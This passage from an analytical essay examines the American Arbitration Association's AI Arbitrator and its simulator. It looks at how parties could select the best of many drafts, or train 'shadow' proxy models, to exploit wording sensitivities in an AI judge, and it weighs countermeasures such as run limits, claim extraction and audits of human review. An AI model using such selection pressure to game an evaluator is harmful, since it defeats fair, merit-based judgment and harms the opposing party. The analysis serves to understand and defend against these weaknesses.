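The user has to check the issues and summaries on every run, so hundreds of runs would be tedious, but ten seem quite feasible. Submitting the best of ten statements would apply 1.4 nats of selection and gain about 1.5 standard deviations in the simulator's assessment. The reasons given in each decision could help more than choosing the best statement. If the contractor sees that the analysis depended on a diary entry, they can address that entry in the next statement, whereas a chatbot's mark out of ten wouldn't show them what to address.

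### Shadow models

Antoine K.F. Smiley and Eugenie Rogers, partners at the law firm Reed Smith, foresaw this kind of testing before the AAA announced its simulator. In a collection of comments, *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Er, Smiley and colleagues, 2025), they imagine parties building "shadow" models that imitate the AI Arbitrator and using them to test and improve arguments in advance. They warn that whoever has the most sophisticated tools could gain a procedural advantage.

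A large contractor or a busy law firm would be best placed to build a proxy judge. Arbitration awards are often confidential, so a firm that holds hundreds of them has examples that a small builder can't get. Simulator results could supply more examples, but probably not enough to train a judge from scratch, since Gao and colleagues' proxies barely beat guessing when trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons. A few dozen results might still help someone adjust the instructions to a capable chatbot.

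Smiley and Rogers made a prediction and did not report an actual case. No published study appears to have measured best-of-n drafting by real disputants, whether with a shadow model, the simulator or an ordinary chatbot, so nobody knows how common it is or how many days it has added to awards.

### Preparation and unequal tools

Testing a case before filing can be ordinary preparation. In the same collection, Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath of McDermott Will & Emery suggested mock arbitrations as a use for an AI arbitrator. A realistic forecast can save both sides the cost of a dispute. A contractor who expects to be paid for forty days and an owner who expects to pay for none have little room to negotiate, but if each runs a fair simulation and gets about twenty-five, they might settle. A cheap simulator could also help a small builder who can't afford a mock panel.

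Repeated testing helps settlement if the contractor averages the results, but can hurt it if the contractor keeps only the best one. Suppose simulated awards for the same statement vary around twenty-five days with a standard deviation of three. The average of ten runs will be close to twenty-five, but the highest will be nearly thirty. A contractor who treats the highest as the forecast may reject an offer of twenty-six days.

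The opposing argument is that one party can use the simulator alone. A richer party could test its case privately and then use a favourable decision to press the other side into a poor settlement. Wolters Kluwer contrasts this with SCC Express, a Stockholm Chamber of Commerce service in which both parties agree to an assessment, a human expert hears both, and the findings arrive within 21 days. The commentary still describes the simulator as useful for planning a case.

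If only one side selects among drafts, it can win most disputes regardless of the merits, as in the invented example earlier. Equal access to selection would help, but Arcadia Alignment's experiments suggest that an owner with one careful reply may not need ten simulations.

What the contractor changes between runs seems a better guide to fairness than the number of runs. If the contractor drops the claim for the fifteen crane days or adds a delivery record for the drawings, the new run tests the substance of the case, and an arbitrator would want to know about either change. Submitting the same claim and exhibits in ten wordings only tests how the judge responds to wording. Any difference in the award comes from clearer explanation or from a weakness in the system, and the contractor profits from both.

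### Limiting the runs

A service could allow each party, say, four simulations per dispute. Choosing the best of four whole statements gains only about one standard deviation, so the simulator alone could do limited damage. But people might treat the limit as a target. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), six writers with a restricted number of prompts alternated between writing and prompting until they had used all their prompts.

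A limit on simulations also does not restrict what happens elsewhere. The contractor can use an ordinary chatbot to choose each paragraph, then run the four simulations on the finalists. A law firm can apply what it learned from one client's simulations to the next client's case. Charging for each run would discourage casual repetition, but it would favour the richer party. If a simulation cost as much as filing a real claim, sixteen would cost $40,000, which a large contractor might pay in a large dispute but a small builder never would.

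It might work better to allow a new run only when the claims or evidence have changed. The simulator could store its result and return the same one if a party had only reworded its text. A party could try to get round this by making trivial changes to an exhibit, but the service would have a log of those attempts.

Arbitrators have less control over parties' private use of AI. According to a Chartered Institute of Arbitrators guideline summarized in Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), a tribunal may require disclosure of AI use that could affect the evidence or the outcome, but it may not otherwise regulate private use that the local courts would generally allow. It is debatable whether generating sixteen drafts of a truthful statement and submitting one could affect the outcome in that sense. A party could also easily hide the other fifteen, since the submitted statement would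 show no trace of them.

### Judging claims instead of prose

Extracting the claims before judging them reduces the advantage more directly. Suppose the arbitrator's system reduces every statement to a list of claims, each with its supporting exhibit, and decides from the list and the exhibits alone. If the contractor's drafts contain only three distinct sets of claims, all equally likely, then choosing among even a thousand drafts can apply at most log 3, or 1.1 nats, of selection to what the judge sees, because differences in tone are removed before judging.

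The AI Arbitrator has a step like this, in which it summarizes the claims and asks the parties to check the summaries. But the AAA doesn't say that the later analysis uses only the summaries, and under the rules both the system and the human arbitrator consider the arguments in the submissions. If the analysis also uses the full statement, most of the protection is lost. The contractor can also influence the analysis through its comments on the summaries, because it can select those from sixteen drafts too.

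Extraction can't supply a missing fact. If a statement leaves out the crane, an accurate summary will too, and it may make the omission harder to notice, because a list of short, well-sourced claims looks complete. Extraction may also drop a legitimate explanation of how several diary entries are connected, which would hurt an honest party whose case depends on that connection.

### The human signature

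A human arbitrator who has the diary can correct what the AI system missed. The AAA makes the arbitrator responsible for detecting errors, and the arbitrator takes part before the draft award exists. But Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's conclusion even when it is wrong. An arbitrator who receives summaries, issue analyses and a finished draft may end up checking the reasoning rather than deciding the case.

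The American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s May 2026 opinion piece *The AI Arbitrator* acknowledges that cynics expect arbitrators to rubber-stamp the drafts, but its writer prefers to believe that they will be especially careful because they know they are part of an important experiment. That may well be true of the first arbitrators, who numbered fewer than ten in late 2025, but it's less reassuring about the five-hundredth routine case. Richman and Sabbath point out that an arbitrator who analyses all the evidence independently may save little time. The AAA reports that cases finish 20% to 25% faster and cost 35% to 45% less, but those figures don't measure how closely anyone checked the drafts.

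Changing the law would only partly help. In February 2026 Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reported that California had moved closer to prohibiting arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Such a ban would make it unlawful for an arbitrator to sign an AI-generated award without real review, but a court would have trouble telling from the award alone whether that review had happened. The ban also wouldn't restrict how parties draft their submissions.

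The AAA could measure the value of human review by planting errors in practice cases. Suppose a draft award gives the contractor 38 days when the diary supports 25. If arbitrators fully correct eight such drafts in ten, the average excess falls from 13 days to 2.6. If they correct only two in ten, the average excess is still 10.4 days, and the arbitrator's signature does very little to protect the owner.
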